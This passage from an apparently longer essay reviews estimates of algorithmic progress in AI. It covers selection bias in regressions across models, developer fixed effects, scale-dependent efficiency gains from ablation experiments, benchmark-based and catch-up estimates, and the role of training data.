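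Whitfill simulated the error using the dataset sizes and dates that Ho and colleagues had collected. Whitfill set the true rate of progress at 45% a year in logarithmic terms, and the typical spread in q at half the average progress accumulated since the start date. The regression estimated progress at 16.5% a year when the correlation between q and ln D was 0.5, and at 93% when it was −0.5. In a summary of the note, *Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, Whitfill says the error could be as much as fourfold in either direction, depending on the degree of selection. These error estimates depend heavily on the assumed spread in q, which nobody has measured.

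More data of the same kind would not reveal the sign of k. In *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) explain that anyone comparing existing models must assume that unmeasured causes of performance are unrelated to the choice under study. Researchers can check that assumption only with experiments or with outside knowledge of how developers make their choices. König and colleagues think the assumption often fails and that researchers have largely ignored the problem.

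Models in the same family share methods, so comparing them provides some outside knowledge. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the capability score rises by an average of 0.168 per unit of ln(compute) within three Llama families. An ordinary regression on compute and release date, across models from many developers, puts algorithmic progress at about 20-fold a year, which implies a rise of only 0.12 per unit. If the family figure is right, k is about −0.27 and the ordinary regression overstates progress. This is weak evidence, because the estimates for the individual families are 0.12, 0.18 and 0.20, and the lowest matches the ordinary regression. Random errors in the compute figures would also lower that regression's slope.

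Leaving out the release date creates the opposite problem. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so a line through all the models is too steep. Its slope is 0.22, and the estimate of algorithmic progress falls to about threefold a year.

### The gap between two exponents

Whitfill also compares the regression's exponent on data, β, with one from controlled experiments. In these experiments, researchers train models of different sizes with the same algorithms, so q doesn't vary and can't bias the result. The experiments give a β of about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues estimated 0.04 in their preprint. The rate of progress is the coefficient on time divided by β, so using 0.37 instead of 0.04 lowers the estimated rate by a factor of about nine.

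Data efficiency grows by 0.9 a year in logarithmic terms, or about 2.5-fold, according to the preprint's coefficients. If that rate is nine times too high, the true rate is 0.1, or about 10% a year, and the doubling time is seven years rather than nine months. Whitfill calls the ninefold figure a first-pass estimate and notes that the two exponents could differ for many reasons besides selection.

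In fact, selection is unlikely to explain the whole gap. For it to turn a true β of 0.37 into an estimate of 0.04, k would have to be −0.89. A developer with ten times the usual amount of data for the date would then have methods about eight times worse than usual. The same selection would also have distorted the coefficient on time, which the ninefold calculation leaves alone. Correcting both coefficients with Whitfill's formulas gives

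d = 0.1 − 0.89·g

This is negative if datasets grew by more than about 12% a year, and they grew much faster. That would mean methods got worse every year, which is hard to believe.

Ho and colleagues attributed their low exponents to the range of compute in their data, over much of which their scaling law and the Chinchilla law have similar slopes. The exponents may also be low because their preferred equation leaves out the irreducible loss, E. Suppose a model has a loss of 3.0, 0.5 of it due to limited data. With β at 0.37, doubling the data removes 23% of that 0.5, lowering the total loss by about 4%. A formula with one data term and no E would need an exponent of only 0.055 to produce the same fall. Ho and colleagues doubted that this mattered, because their exponents barely changed when they added E. But the regression estimated E at almost exactly zero for their main collection of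 text, so the check is weak evidence about what would happen if E were large.

In the 2026 Epoch AI newsletter essay, Ho responded to Whitfill's argument, conceding that the assumption of equal software quality across laboratories is "clearly false" and calling the argument potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal". Ho's best guess is still that software progress is about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of twofold to 50-fold. That guess covers later stages of training as well as the pre-training in the original study. Ho believes progress is fast mainly because several methods all suggest it. Most of these methods compare models whose compute the developers chose, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

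### Comparing models from the same developer

One way to reduce the bias is to give each developer its own level of efficiency. Mertens and colleagues did this with 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Their equation is

ln(y/(1 − y)) = constant + a·log₁₀(C) + period effect + developer effect + model effect

where y is the MMLU-Pro score, adjusted for random guessing, and C is training compute. The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer. There are three release periods, and each of ten major developers has its own effect, while the others share effects according to the average compute of their models. The model effect is whatever remains.

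The estimate of a is 0.79, so ten times the compute raises the log-odds by 0.79. Dividing any other effect by a gives the equivalent number of tenfold increases in compute. For example, the log-odds were 0.69 higher in the last period than in the first, for the same compute and developer. Shared progress was therefore equivalent to a 10^(0.69/0.79), or 7.5-fold, increase in compute. The midpoints of the two periods are about 1.6 years apart, so the gain is roughly 3.5-fold a year.

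Developers also differ greatly in how much they get out of their compute. DeepSeek gets 2.3 times as much out of its compute as small developers do, and Microsoft gets about 60 times as much. Even among models from the same developer and period, those at the 90th percentile of efficiency get 41 times as much out of their compute as those at the 10th.

These differences matter more for small models than for the frontier. The table breaks down the change in log-odds within each of two pairs of models. The first pair consists of the highest-scoring models from the first and last periods. The second pair shows how major developers reduced the compute needed for a score of 15%.

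| Source of change | Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Flan UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B and scored 85%, compared with 30% for Llama 2 70B. Compute alone accounts for more than the whole difference in score. Mertens and colleagues summarise the frontier result as compute explaining 80–90% of performance differences. In their detailed results, compute's share of the top model's performance rises from 77% to 88%.

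In the second pair, the score barely changed while compute fell 50-fold, and developers' own techniques contributed about as much as shared progress. With small developers included, compute fell almost 8,000-fold. Some of these savings may depend on compute used earlier or by other developers, because developers often train small models on the outputs of larger ones (distillation). Epoch AI notes that the usual compute figures leave out the larger model.

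The frontier result depends on using the same value of a for models of all sizes. With the lower estimate of 0.47 for major developers' larger models, the 5,000-fold increase in compute adds 1.7 to the log-odds instead of 2.9, or about two thirds of the total increase. The GPT-4.5 compute figure is an outside estimate. If it is ten times too high, compute's contribution is overstated by 0.8 and the individual model's is understated by the same amount. Without the proprietary models that rely on such estimates, the top model in the last period is DeepSeek V3, and compute contributes 1.5, which is still the largest contribution.

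Estimates of shared progress are even less stable:

| Sample | Number of models | a | Period effect | Gain from shared progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All developers | 809 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 7.5-fold |
| Major developers | 122 | 0.89 | 0.31 | 2.2-fold |
| Major developers, less compute | 61 | 1.10 | 0.26 | 1.7-fold |
| Major developers, more compute | 61 | 0.47 | 0.80 | 51-fold |

The second and third period effects are not statistically distinguishable from zero. The full sample of 809 models also contains less information than its size suggests, because 770 of them come from a leaderboard of open models and derive from 211 base models, and modified versions of the same base model have the same compute figure. König and colleagues describe a general trade-off in pooling many families. It makes an estimate more precise, but if the effect of compute differs between families, the average may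 not apply to the ones a forecaster cares about.

### What developer effects leave behind

Developer effects remove the bias caused by lasting differences between companies. If Google always has better methods than a small start-up and always uses more compute, the Google effect absorbs the advantage, and the estimate of a depends on comparisons between Google's own models.

They don't remove the bias from changes within a company. A developer will still make compute look too valuable if its methods improve faster than the field's while its compute also grows faster, or if it saves its best methods for its largest runs. A developer that puts unusual effort into making small models efficient will make compute look less valuable than it is. The 41-fold spread within developers is wide enough to allow a lot of this kind of selection.

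Developer effects can make the remaining bias worse. They remove all differences in average compute between companies, which leaves less variation for estimating a, so errors in the compute figures and selection within companies have more influence on the result. The developer effects are also very uncertain for companies with few models in the data. OpenAI's is 0.81 with a standard error of 0.69, so even if a is exactly 0.79, OpenAI's efficiency could be anywhere from a fifth of small developers' to about 550 times theirs.

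### An instrument for compute

Whitfill suggests looking for an instrument, which is a variable that changes how much compute developers use but is unrelated to the quality of their methods. If z is such a variable, then

a = Cov(z, performance)/Cov(z, ln C)

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two variables move together.

Suppose a factory fault delays chip deliveries to a random half of a group of developers, who then do training runs a quarter of the planned size. Their ln C is 1.39 lower on average than the other half's. If their models score 1.39 points lower, the estimate of a is 1. Differences in methods don't bias this estimate, because the fault was as likely to affect good developers as bad ones.

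An instrument must have a real effect on compute (the relevance condition) and affect performance only through compute (the exclusion condition). *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies the same conditions when estimating how the price of researchers relative to compute changes the mix of the two that AI firms use. More productive researchers might earn higher wages and also use more compute each, which would bias a simple comparison. The study therefore uses local wages for skilled workers as an instrument for the relative price each firm faces. Local wages strongly influence what a firm must pay, and the study assumes that they affect its mix of researchers and compute only through that price.

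Local wages would probably fail as an instrument for training compute, because places with high wages also tend to attract the best researchers. Most shocks to chip supply have a similar problem, because they change how many experiments a developer can run and how hard it works on efficiency. Over longer periods, the growth of compute can influence which methods researchers look for. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that scaling up may have led developers to find methods that work best at large scale.

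A good instrument would therefore have to change compute after a developer had settled on its methods but before the training run, with too little time to adapt. It would also have to affect many developers, because one or two accidents would not average out the differences between them. But only a few companies train frontier models. Whitfill also suggests running experiments in which researchers themselves assign the compute or the algorithms.

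## Ablation experiments: efficiency gains that depend on scale

An ablation is a controlled experiment in which researchers replace one part of a system with an older version and measure how much worse the system performs.

Ablation experiments usually report a single compute-equivalent gain for each part. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT instead treat the gain as a function of compute. If an old method needs C operations to reach some loss and a new method needs C/f(C), the gain is f(C). One small experiment is enough to measure f if it is the same at every scale, but if f grows with C, the new method is a scale-dependent innovation and a small experiment understates its gain for a large model.

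### Small gains that overlap

Gundlach and colleagues first tested improvements to language models one at a time. They took a modern Transformer with only 3.6 million parameters, swapped individual components for older ones, and compared how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3. They chose that loss because every version could reach it, but it is a poor one, equivalent to always giving the correct next token a probability of 0.5%.

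| Newer method | Older method | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling the network's internal values before each processing step | Rescaling them afterwards | 1.87 |
| AdamW, a rule for adjusting parameters in training | SGD, a simpler rule | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of word order | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a function inside each layer | GeLU | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm, a simplified form of rescaling | Layer normalisation | 1.09 |
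| Newer schedules for shrinking the adjustments | Older schedules | under 1.05 |

They also built a "retro" Transformer, close to the original 2017 design, by reverting four of these components at once. The product of the individual gains is 3.55-fold, but the modern design's measured gain over the retro one was 1.33-fold. For the whole change from an LSTM to the modern Transformer, the product of the individual gains is 21.7-fold, and the measured gain was 7.9-fold.

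A likely reason is that designers fit the parts of a system to each other. Gundlach and colleagues compare an old component in a new model to a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than in a Model T. Swapping in old parts one at a time then makes each newer part look more valuable than it was.

The size of this overlap is uncertain. The 1.33 comes from curves fitted to many training runs. Comparing individual training curves gives 2.7, which is much closer to the predicted 3.55. For the LSTM, the same change in method lowers the measured gain from 7.9 to 5.9, which is further from the prediction.

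### A steeper curve for Transformers

To find out whether the gains grow with compute, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs, retro Transformers and modern Transformers at a range of sizes up to 29 million parameters. For each design they fitted

L − 1.9 = k·C^(−s)

where L is the loss, C is training compute and 1.9 is their estimate of the irreducible loss. The constant k sets the height of the curve, and s sets how steeply the rest of the loss falls as compute grows.

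The estimated s was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the retro Transformer and 0.093 for the modern one. Increasing compute tenfold therefore removes 14% of the reducible loss with an LSTM and about 19% with either Transformer. The slope changed mostly with the switch to the Transformer and barely with later refinements.

If a retro Transformer is trained with ten times as much compute, an LSTM needs 10^(0.089/0.067), or about 21, times as much compute as before to match the improvement. The Transformer's compute-equivalent gain over the LSTM therefore roughly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute, even though neither design has changed.

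### Rebuilding the gains of 2012–2023

At a loss of 5.3, which takes a Transformer about 10¹⁵ FLOP, the retro Transformer is about six times as efficient as the LSTM (7.9 divided by 1.33). Gundlach and colleagues estimate that frontier models in 2023 used 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which is about seven tenfold increases in compute. Multiplying six by 2.1 for each tenfold increase gives a gain of roughly 1,100. Their own figure is about 1,300, which they divide between the new design and a better way of using it.

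The second part concerns how developers split compute between model size and data. Under a rule that Jared Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, a developer with ten times the compute should train a model 5.4 times as large on 1.9 times as much data. Under the Chinchilla law of 2022, the model should be 2.8 times as large and the dataset 3.5 times as large. The two rules differ more as compute grows, so following the older one wastes a larger share of the compute. A formula in the paper puts the efficiency gain from switching at about 1.2 times at 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.7 times at 1.3 × 10²² and 7 times at 10²³.

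| Change, at 2023 frontier compute | Gain | Logarithm (base 10) | Share of logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to a Transformer sized by Kaplan's rule | 352 | 2.55 | 72% |
| Rebalancing model size and data | 3.7 | 0.57 | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 | 0.41 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 3.53 | 100% |

The gains multiply, so their logarithms add, which gives a fair way to divide the total. The two scale-dependent changes account for 3.12 of the total logarithm of 3.53, or 88%. Their share is so large partly because their gains grew as scale increased by seven orders of magnitude, while most of the other gains stayed near their small-scale values.

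Some of the remaining 2.6 may also depend on scale. The curves for the retro and modern Transformers are nearly parallel, but the small difference in their slopes (0.089 and 0.093) would double the modern design's advantage if compute grew ten-million-fold.

The figure for rebalancing is less certain than the measured slopes because it comes from a calculation with the Chinchilla law, not from new training runs. The calculation also assumes that developers would otherwise have followed Kaplan's rule exactly. At PaLM's training compute, the rule gives more than two trillion parameters, but PaLM had 540 billion. Ho and colleagues estimated a gain of only 1.6 at that scale.

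The total gain of 3,360-fold is about a seventh of the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated. Gundlach and colleagues' figure covers eleven years and Ho and colleagues' covers nine, so it is better to compare annual gains, which are 2.1-fold for Gundlach and colleagues and about threefold for Ho and colleagues.

Part of the gap is probably due to gains that the new total leaves out. Gundlach and colleagues estimate from other studies that, for small models, better training data gave a threefold gain and better ways of splitting text into tokens gave a 1.6-fold gain. If both gains were as large at the frontier, including them would raise the total to about 16,000-fold, or 2.4-fold a year.

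Small models improved much less. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the efficiency gain since the LSTM could be only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that Moore's law implies over a decade.

### Progress that depends on the reference

When efficiency gains depend on scale, measured algorithmic progress can be rapid even if nobody is inventing anything. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, each with more compute than the last. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, while a dense model uses all of them. The researchers assume that a mixture-of-experts model is twice as efficient as a dense one at every scale.

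Measured against an LSTM, the efficiency of these models grows by 63% a year. With the fitted slopes, that corresponds to compute growing about 3.5-fold a year. The table starts from an arbitrary gain of 1,000:

| Year | Training compute | Gain over an LSTM | Gain over a dense Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 1,630 | 2 |
| 2 | 12 | 2,660 | 2 |
| 3 | 43 | 4,330 | 2 |

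Every model in the series uses the same methods. The values in the third column grow only because an LSTM would fall further behind at each new scale. Comparing the models with a dense Transformer shows no progress, and comparing them with a Transformer sized by Kaplan's rule gives a different rate from either.

Both sets of figures are correct, but they measure different things. The LSTM comparison shows how much extra compute a developer would now need if they went back to the old design, not how much next year's methods will improve on this year's.

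A formula with a time trend can wrongly count the growing lead over an LSTM as ongoing progress from new ideas. Hernandez and Brown's AlexNet test avoids this error because its target accuracy is fixed. If methods don't change, the compute needed to reach that target stays the same, however large other models become. But because the target dates from 2012, the test also misses most of the benefit of methods that need scale.

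### When better algorithms need more compute

Cunningham and colleagues compare two simple models of how algorithms and compute combine. Here C is an index of AI capability, A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute:

C = A·T

C = min(A, T)·T

The first is the usual model of effective compute, in which doubling A always doubles C. In the second, better algorithms raise C only while A is below T. Once A reaches T, C stays at T² until compute grows.

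| | A | T | C = A·T | C = min(A, T)·T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Better algorithms only | 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 100 |
| More compute only | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Both | 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Both models predict a hundredfold rise in capability when algorithms and compute improve together, so the historical record fits either one. Their predictions differ in the second row, where only algorithms improve.

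Under the second model, an analyst can also measure algorithmic progress that never happened. Suppose researchers have already raised A to 100 while T is still 10. If developers then increase T to 100 without finding any new methods, C rises from 100 to 10,000. An analyst who estimates the quality of algorithms as C/T will see it rise from 10 to 100, even though A hasn't changed.

Cunningham and colleagues offer the second model as an extreme case, and the evidence suggests that actual progress falls between the two models. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) uses figures from an earlier version of the MIT paper to compare progress with and without growing compute. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency rose 21,400-fold along the compute frontier, doubling about every 7 months, but only 155-fold at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP, doubling about every 13 months. Better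 algorithms therefore helped even at constant compute, although nearly all of the 155-fold gain came from the switch from LSTMs to Transformers.

### How far the curves can stretch

The main weakness of this evidence is that the experiments used far less compute than frontier training runs. The LSTM runs stopped at around 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the gap for LSTMs is, if anything, larger than the five orders of magnitude in Epoch AI's objection to extrapolating. If the gain is 3,360-fold, an LSTM would need about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match a Transformer trained with 1.3 × 10²², which is several hundred million times the compute of the largest LSTM in the experiments.

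Over such a distance, a small error in the slope has a huge effect. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by making the gap between the LSTM and Transformer slopes 25% larger or smaller. When they kept the altered curve passing through the loss measured at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain ranged from 485× to about 36,000×. When they changed the slope alone, it ranged from 17× to 2.16 million×. The narrower range is more meaningful because the curves behind the wider one no longer match the losses observed in the experiments. The narrower range still includes Ho and colleagues' estimate of 22,000×.

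The scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain in every version of this test, so that finding is more robust than the estimate of the total gain. The total has changed between versions of the paper, and the 2026 ICML listing of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* still gives 6,930, about twice the current figure.

The statistical error in each slope is at most 0.001, far too small to change the gap by 25%, but poor tuning of the LSTM could change it that much. Researchers spent years learning how to train large Transformers well, and few have tried to do the same for LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues used one-layer LSTMs because two layers did worse at every size they tested, but deeper networks might do better at sizes they couldn't test. A better LSTM recipe for large scales would steepen its curve and reduce the Transformer's advantage.

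The other studies they cite have mixed results. Droppo and Elibol found in 2021 that Transformers also had a steeper curve than LSTMs in speech models. Bansal and colleagues found little difference between pure Transformers and Transformer-LSTM hybrids in translation, though they measured the benefit of more data rather than more compute.

The experiments also held the training text fixed and varied only the model and how it was trained. Gundlach and colleagues took their threefold estimate for data from a comparison of public datasets, and better data could itself change the slope in either direction. Forethought describes a study in which the benefit of filtering out low-quality text shrank as compute grew, until it was best not to filter at all.

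Forethought also doubts that mixture-of-experts models give a constant twofold gain. It cites two studies in which the gain grew with compute, one estimating it at sevenfold at 10²² FLOP and the other at 20-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP. The estimates differ, but if either study is right that the gain grows with compute, the models in the reference example would also show some progress against a dense Transformer, though that progress would still come from compute rather than a new method.

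### Methods that need a large model

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) had already proposed sorting innovations by how their benefits change with scale. Compute-independent advances give similar gains at low and high compute, while compute-dependent advances give large gains at high compute but do little at low compute, or even make a model worse.

The first estimates of efficiency gains came from published results. The compute-dependent group included the Transformer (20- to 50-fold), mixture-of-experts models (7- to 11-fold) and sparse attention (5- to 7-fold), which relates each token to only some of the earlier ones. The compute-independent group included rotary encoding and layer normalisation (about 1.7-fold each).

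The larger estimates are rough. The 50-fold figure for the Transformer comes from comparing a single Transformer with an ensemble, a group of older models whose combined predictions take extra compute. The 11-fold figure for mixture-of-experts models comes from comparing the training times of DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, two models that also differed in chips, data and other methods.

Sanderson and colleagues then trained small versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, adding one method at a time. They measured how many training steps each version needed to match the baseline:

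| Method | Their classification | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalisation, rotary encoding and FlashAttention | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |

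Multi-query attention saves memory by sharing some of the model's calculations, and FlashAttention speeds up training by moving less data around the chip. Sanderson and colleagues read the first two rows as confirming their classification, because both methods did better in the larger model. But neither reached a gain of one, so the experiment didn't show the large benefits that are supposed to appear at scale.

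The supposedly scale-independent methods also depended on scale, but in the opposite direction. Their combined gain fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. If that decline continued, these methods would help very little at the frontier, which would weaken the argument that they could sustain progress without more compute. Two model sizes are too few to tell whether the decline would continue.

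The results for the larger model are also inconsistent. Sparse attention reached a loss of 3.42, compared with 3.54 for the baseline. By the paper's definition, a method that beats the baseline's final loss within the same number of steps must have a gain of at least one, yet the reported gain is 0.96. The experiments are therefore weak support for the classification, and the measured slopes of LSTMs and Transformers are better evidence that some gains depend on scale.

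### Whether compute steered the research

Even if the slopes are right, they describe only the methods that researchers found while compute was growing quickly. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that this growth may have influenced which methods researchers looked for. A developer who expects ten times as much compute next year has much more reason to look for methods that will use it well than to perfect small training runs. Economists call this directed technical change, meaning that incentives influence which kinds of technology people develop.

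If compute stopped growing, researchers would have a reason to look for methods that get more out of runs of a fixed size. Cunningham and colleagues note that academic laboratories, which have little compute, already do this to some extent. The past dominance of scale-dependent methods would then be weaker evidence of what researchers could find under a compute limit.

Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and the Transformer fits it poorly. According to the earlier figures that Forethought reports, the Transformer already had a 91-fold advantage over the LSTM at the compute used when it appeared in 2017. Later growth in compute made the gain larger, but developers already had ample reason to adopt the Transformer without expecting that growth.

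More compute can also make good methods easier to recognise. A new method with a small gain may lose to an older one that researchers have tuned carefully. Forethought gives the example of a world that reached 2026 without discovering the Transformer. Even a badly built Transformer might then beat an LSTM by a factor of 100, so researchers would probably notice it soon, whereas at small scale they could easily have missed it.

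How much this matters depends on whether researchers can predict large-scale results from small tests. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), a post about the experiments with small GPT-2 models, includes an objection from Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought. Davidson argues that researchers may be able to extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though fewer runs take place at the frontier. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory can now use dozens or hundreds of advanced chips, which may be enough to show that a method improves with scale.

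DeepSeek offers a partial test of the steering argument, because export controls limited its access to chips. Josephson observes that even so, its most important methods, such as mixture-of-experts models, work best at scale. That counts somewhat against the idea that a shortage of compute leads researchers to a different kind of method. But DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours to train, so its developers had far more compute than an academic laboratory and could expect to benefit from methods that needed it.

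## Benchmark estimates since 2023 and the role of data

The ablation experiments and the earlier scaling-law fits for language models both measured progress by loss. Loss is a good measure when developers improve models mainly by training them to predict text. Since 2023, much of the improvement has come from post-training, in which developers take a model that already predicts text and teach it to follow instructions or reward it for solving problems. A model that learns to reason at length can solve many more mathematics problems without getting any better at predicting Wikipedia articles. Epoch AI cites a roughly tenfold efficiency gain from early reasoning models on some science and mathematics tests, a gain that would not show up in loss.

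Scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) reflect progress, but the best models often master a benchmark within a year or two of its release. Measuring progress over a longer period requires a way to compare models tested on different benchmarks.

### One scale for many tests

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* fits a single formula to 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks:

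score = σ(α·(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. As in the vision formula, σ keeps the result between zero and one. A model scores 50% when C equals D.

Suppose two benchmarks both have an α of 1, and the easier one has a difficulty of 0. An old model scores 73% on the easier benchmark and 27% on the harder one, so its capability is 1 and the harder benchmark's difficulty is 2. A new model that takes only the harder benchmark and scores 73% must have a capability of 3. The old model's scores put both benchmarks on the same scale, so the new model doesn't have to take both.

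The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary. The researchers set them by giving WinoGrande, an easy test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and an α of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, and the frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the same method to newer data and rescales the results. Epoch AI finds that the ECI frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index in September 2026 with 166 points, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. On software engineering benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 led with 167 points to GPT-6 Astra's 164. A single capability score hides such differences, so any rate of progress based on that score depends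 partly on which benchmarks it includes.

### From capability to algorithmic progress

To separate better methods from more compute, the Rosetta Stone researchers use

C = k·ln(F) + b

where F is training compute and b is the quality of a model's algorithms and data. They estimate k within model families and then calculate b for every other model as C − k·ln(F). Their average k is 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among frontier models. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

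At the same k, compute growing fivefold a year adds 0.27 units of capability a year. Compute and better methods would then each account for about half of the rise in frontier capability.

The weak point is k, which is estimated from 12 models in three Llama families. Using only the Llama 2 family gives a fourfold fall in compute a year, and using only Llama 3.1 gives a 20-fold fall. Including statistical error widens the range to between no progress and a 50-fold fall. The researchers also compared models of similar capability directly, without estimating k. The results ranged from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold.

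The sixfold figure also depends on the assumption that all progress raises b. If better methods raise k instead, the gain depends on scale, as it did in the ablation experiments. The researchers acknowledge that progress might therefore be faster at larger scales, but they had too few frontier models at sufficiently different scales to test this.

### Catching up with an earlier frontier

In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Scher (2025) estimated how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls. Scher measured capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. At each of a series of score levels, Scher found the models that had reached that score with less compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line to the logarithm of their compute over time. The median fall across levels was 16-fold a year. An average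 weighted towards the levels Scher trusted most was 57-fold a year, which Scher rounded to 60.

The higher figure depends heavily on outliers. For scores of at least 45, the fitted fall is about 30,000-fold a year, based on models released within seven months of each other. The first was Grok 3, which xAI trained with an unusually large amount of compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with far less, and Scher accepts that algorithms did not improve that much in a week. Leaving out Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, another compute-heavy model, lowers the weighted average to 44-fold but leaves the median at 16-fold.

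Some of the saving in training compute also comes from using more compute to run the model. Scher compares two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months later, took about a tenth as much compute to train, and did better on benchmarks. But it costs more to run, because it writes many more tokens for each answer. Scher thinks this extra cost matters little for assessing dangerous capabilities, since running a model is usually cheap compared with what a malicious group could afford. It matters more for dividing progress between ideas and inputs, because inference compute is also an input.

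Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured the cost of running models instead. They collected prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and estimated how fast the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell. For the most competitive models it fell five- to tenfold a year, but part of that came from companies cutting their profit margins and from cheaper hardware. To remove the effect of profit margins, they looked only at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so competition should keep prices close to costs. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, the price of these models fell 4.6-fold a year. After adjusting for a 30% annual fall in hardware costs, the price fell 3.2-fold a year.

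That figure covers only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. When they included all open-weight models, the hardware-adjusted figure was 0.85 (90% interval 0.4 to 1.7), which means efficiency fell slightly. They also found that holding price constant halved the annual improvement in GPQA Diamond scores among the most competitive models.

| Estimate | What falls | Fall per year | Range |
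|---|---|---|---|
| Scher, median | Training compute to match an earlier model | 16-fold | |
| Scher, weighted average | The same | about 60-fold | |
| Scher, overall judgement | The same | 20-fold | 2 to 200 (80%) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Training compute for a given capability, from frontier models | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues | Cost of running open models, after hardware | about 3-fold | 1.5 to 6.8 (90%) |
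| Ho's best guess for Epoch AI | All training compute, including post-training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 (80%) |

Ho's best guess also draws on individual comparisons. In one, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which used the same training compute as GPT-3, scored much higher on a broad knowledge test, which implies efficiency gains of two- to fivefold a year.

Newer publications have mostly reused existing estimates. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites the sixfold figure, and *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a range from threefold to 60-fold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) draws on four estimates, ranging from about 1.1-fold to 3.2-fold a year. The lowest includes only the scale-independent gains from the MIT ablation experiments.

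### Why followers improve faster

A catch-up rate shows how soon a developer with less compute can match today's best model, while a frontier rate shows how much the best model itself will improve from better methods. Scher points out that the frontier rate is harder to measure because it depends on something nobody did, such as training a far larger model with 2012 methods.

Followers have an advantage because they know that a capability is achievable, and often roughly how, and they can use the leading model to produce training data. Suppose a leader trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP, and a follower uses its outputs to match it with 10²⁵. The catch-up gain is tenfold, but the leader can't use the same method to match a 10²⁷ FLOP model, because no such model exists to learn from.

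Methods could also be improving faster at the frontier than among followers. If extra compute brings sharply diminishing returns at the frontier, an improvement in methods there may be worth a very large amount of compute. But Mertens and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach a fixed low score fell 50-fold, while compute explained most progress at the top, which suggests that followers have benefited more from better methods so far.

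### Is better data an idea or an input?

If efficiency grew tenfold a year, it would have grown about a millionfold in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Ho finds that hard to reconcile with how similar the two models' algorithms are. Part of the explanation may be that some methods work better at larger scale, and another part may be that developers now train on much better data.

Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that forecasters should treat data as a third source of progress, separate from compute and algorithms. Qwen3 has almost the same architecture and training setup as the 2023 model Llama 2 but performs far better. Millidge attributes nearly all of the difference to data. Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 also learned from large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions that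 resemble the benchmarks.

Developers also spend heavily on data. Millidge puts the revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that supply training data, at around $1 billion each, most of it apparently from large AI laboratories. Epoch AI says that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data-related costs. The money goes to doctors and scientists, who write questions and model answers, and to programmers, who build training environments such as copies of websites where an AI agent can practise booking a flight.

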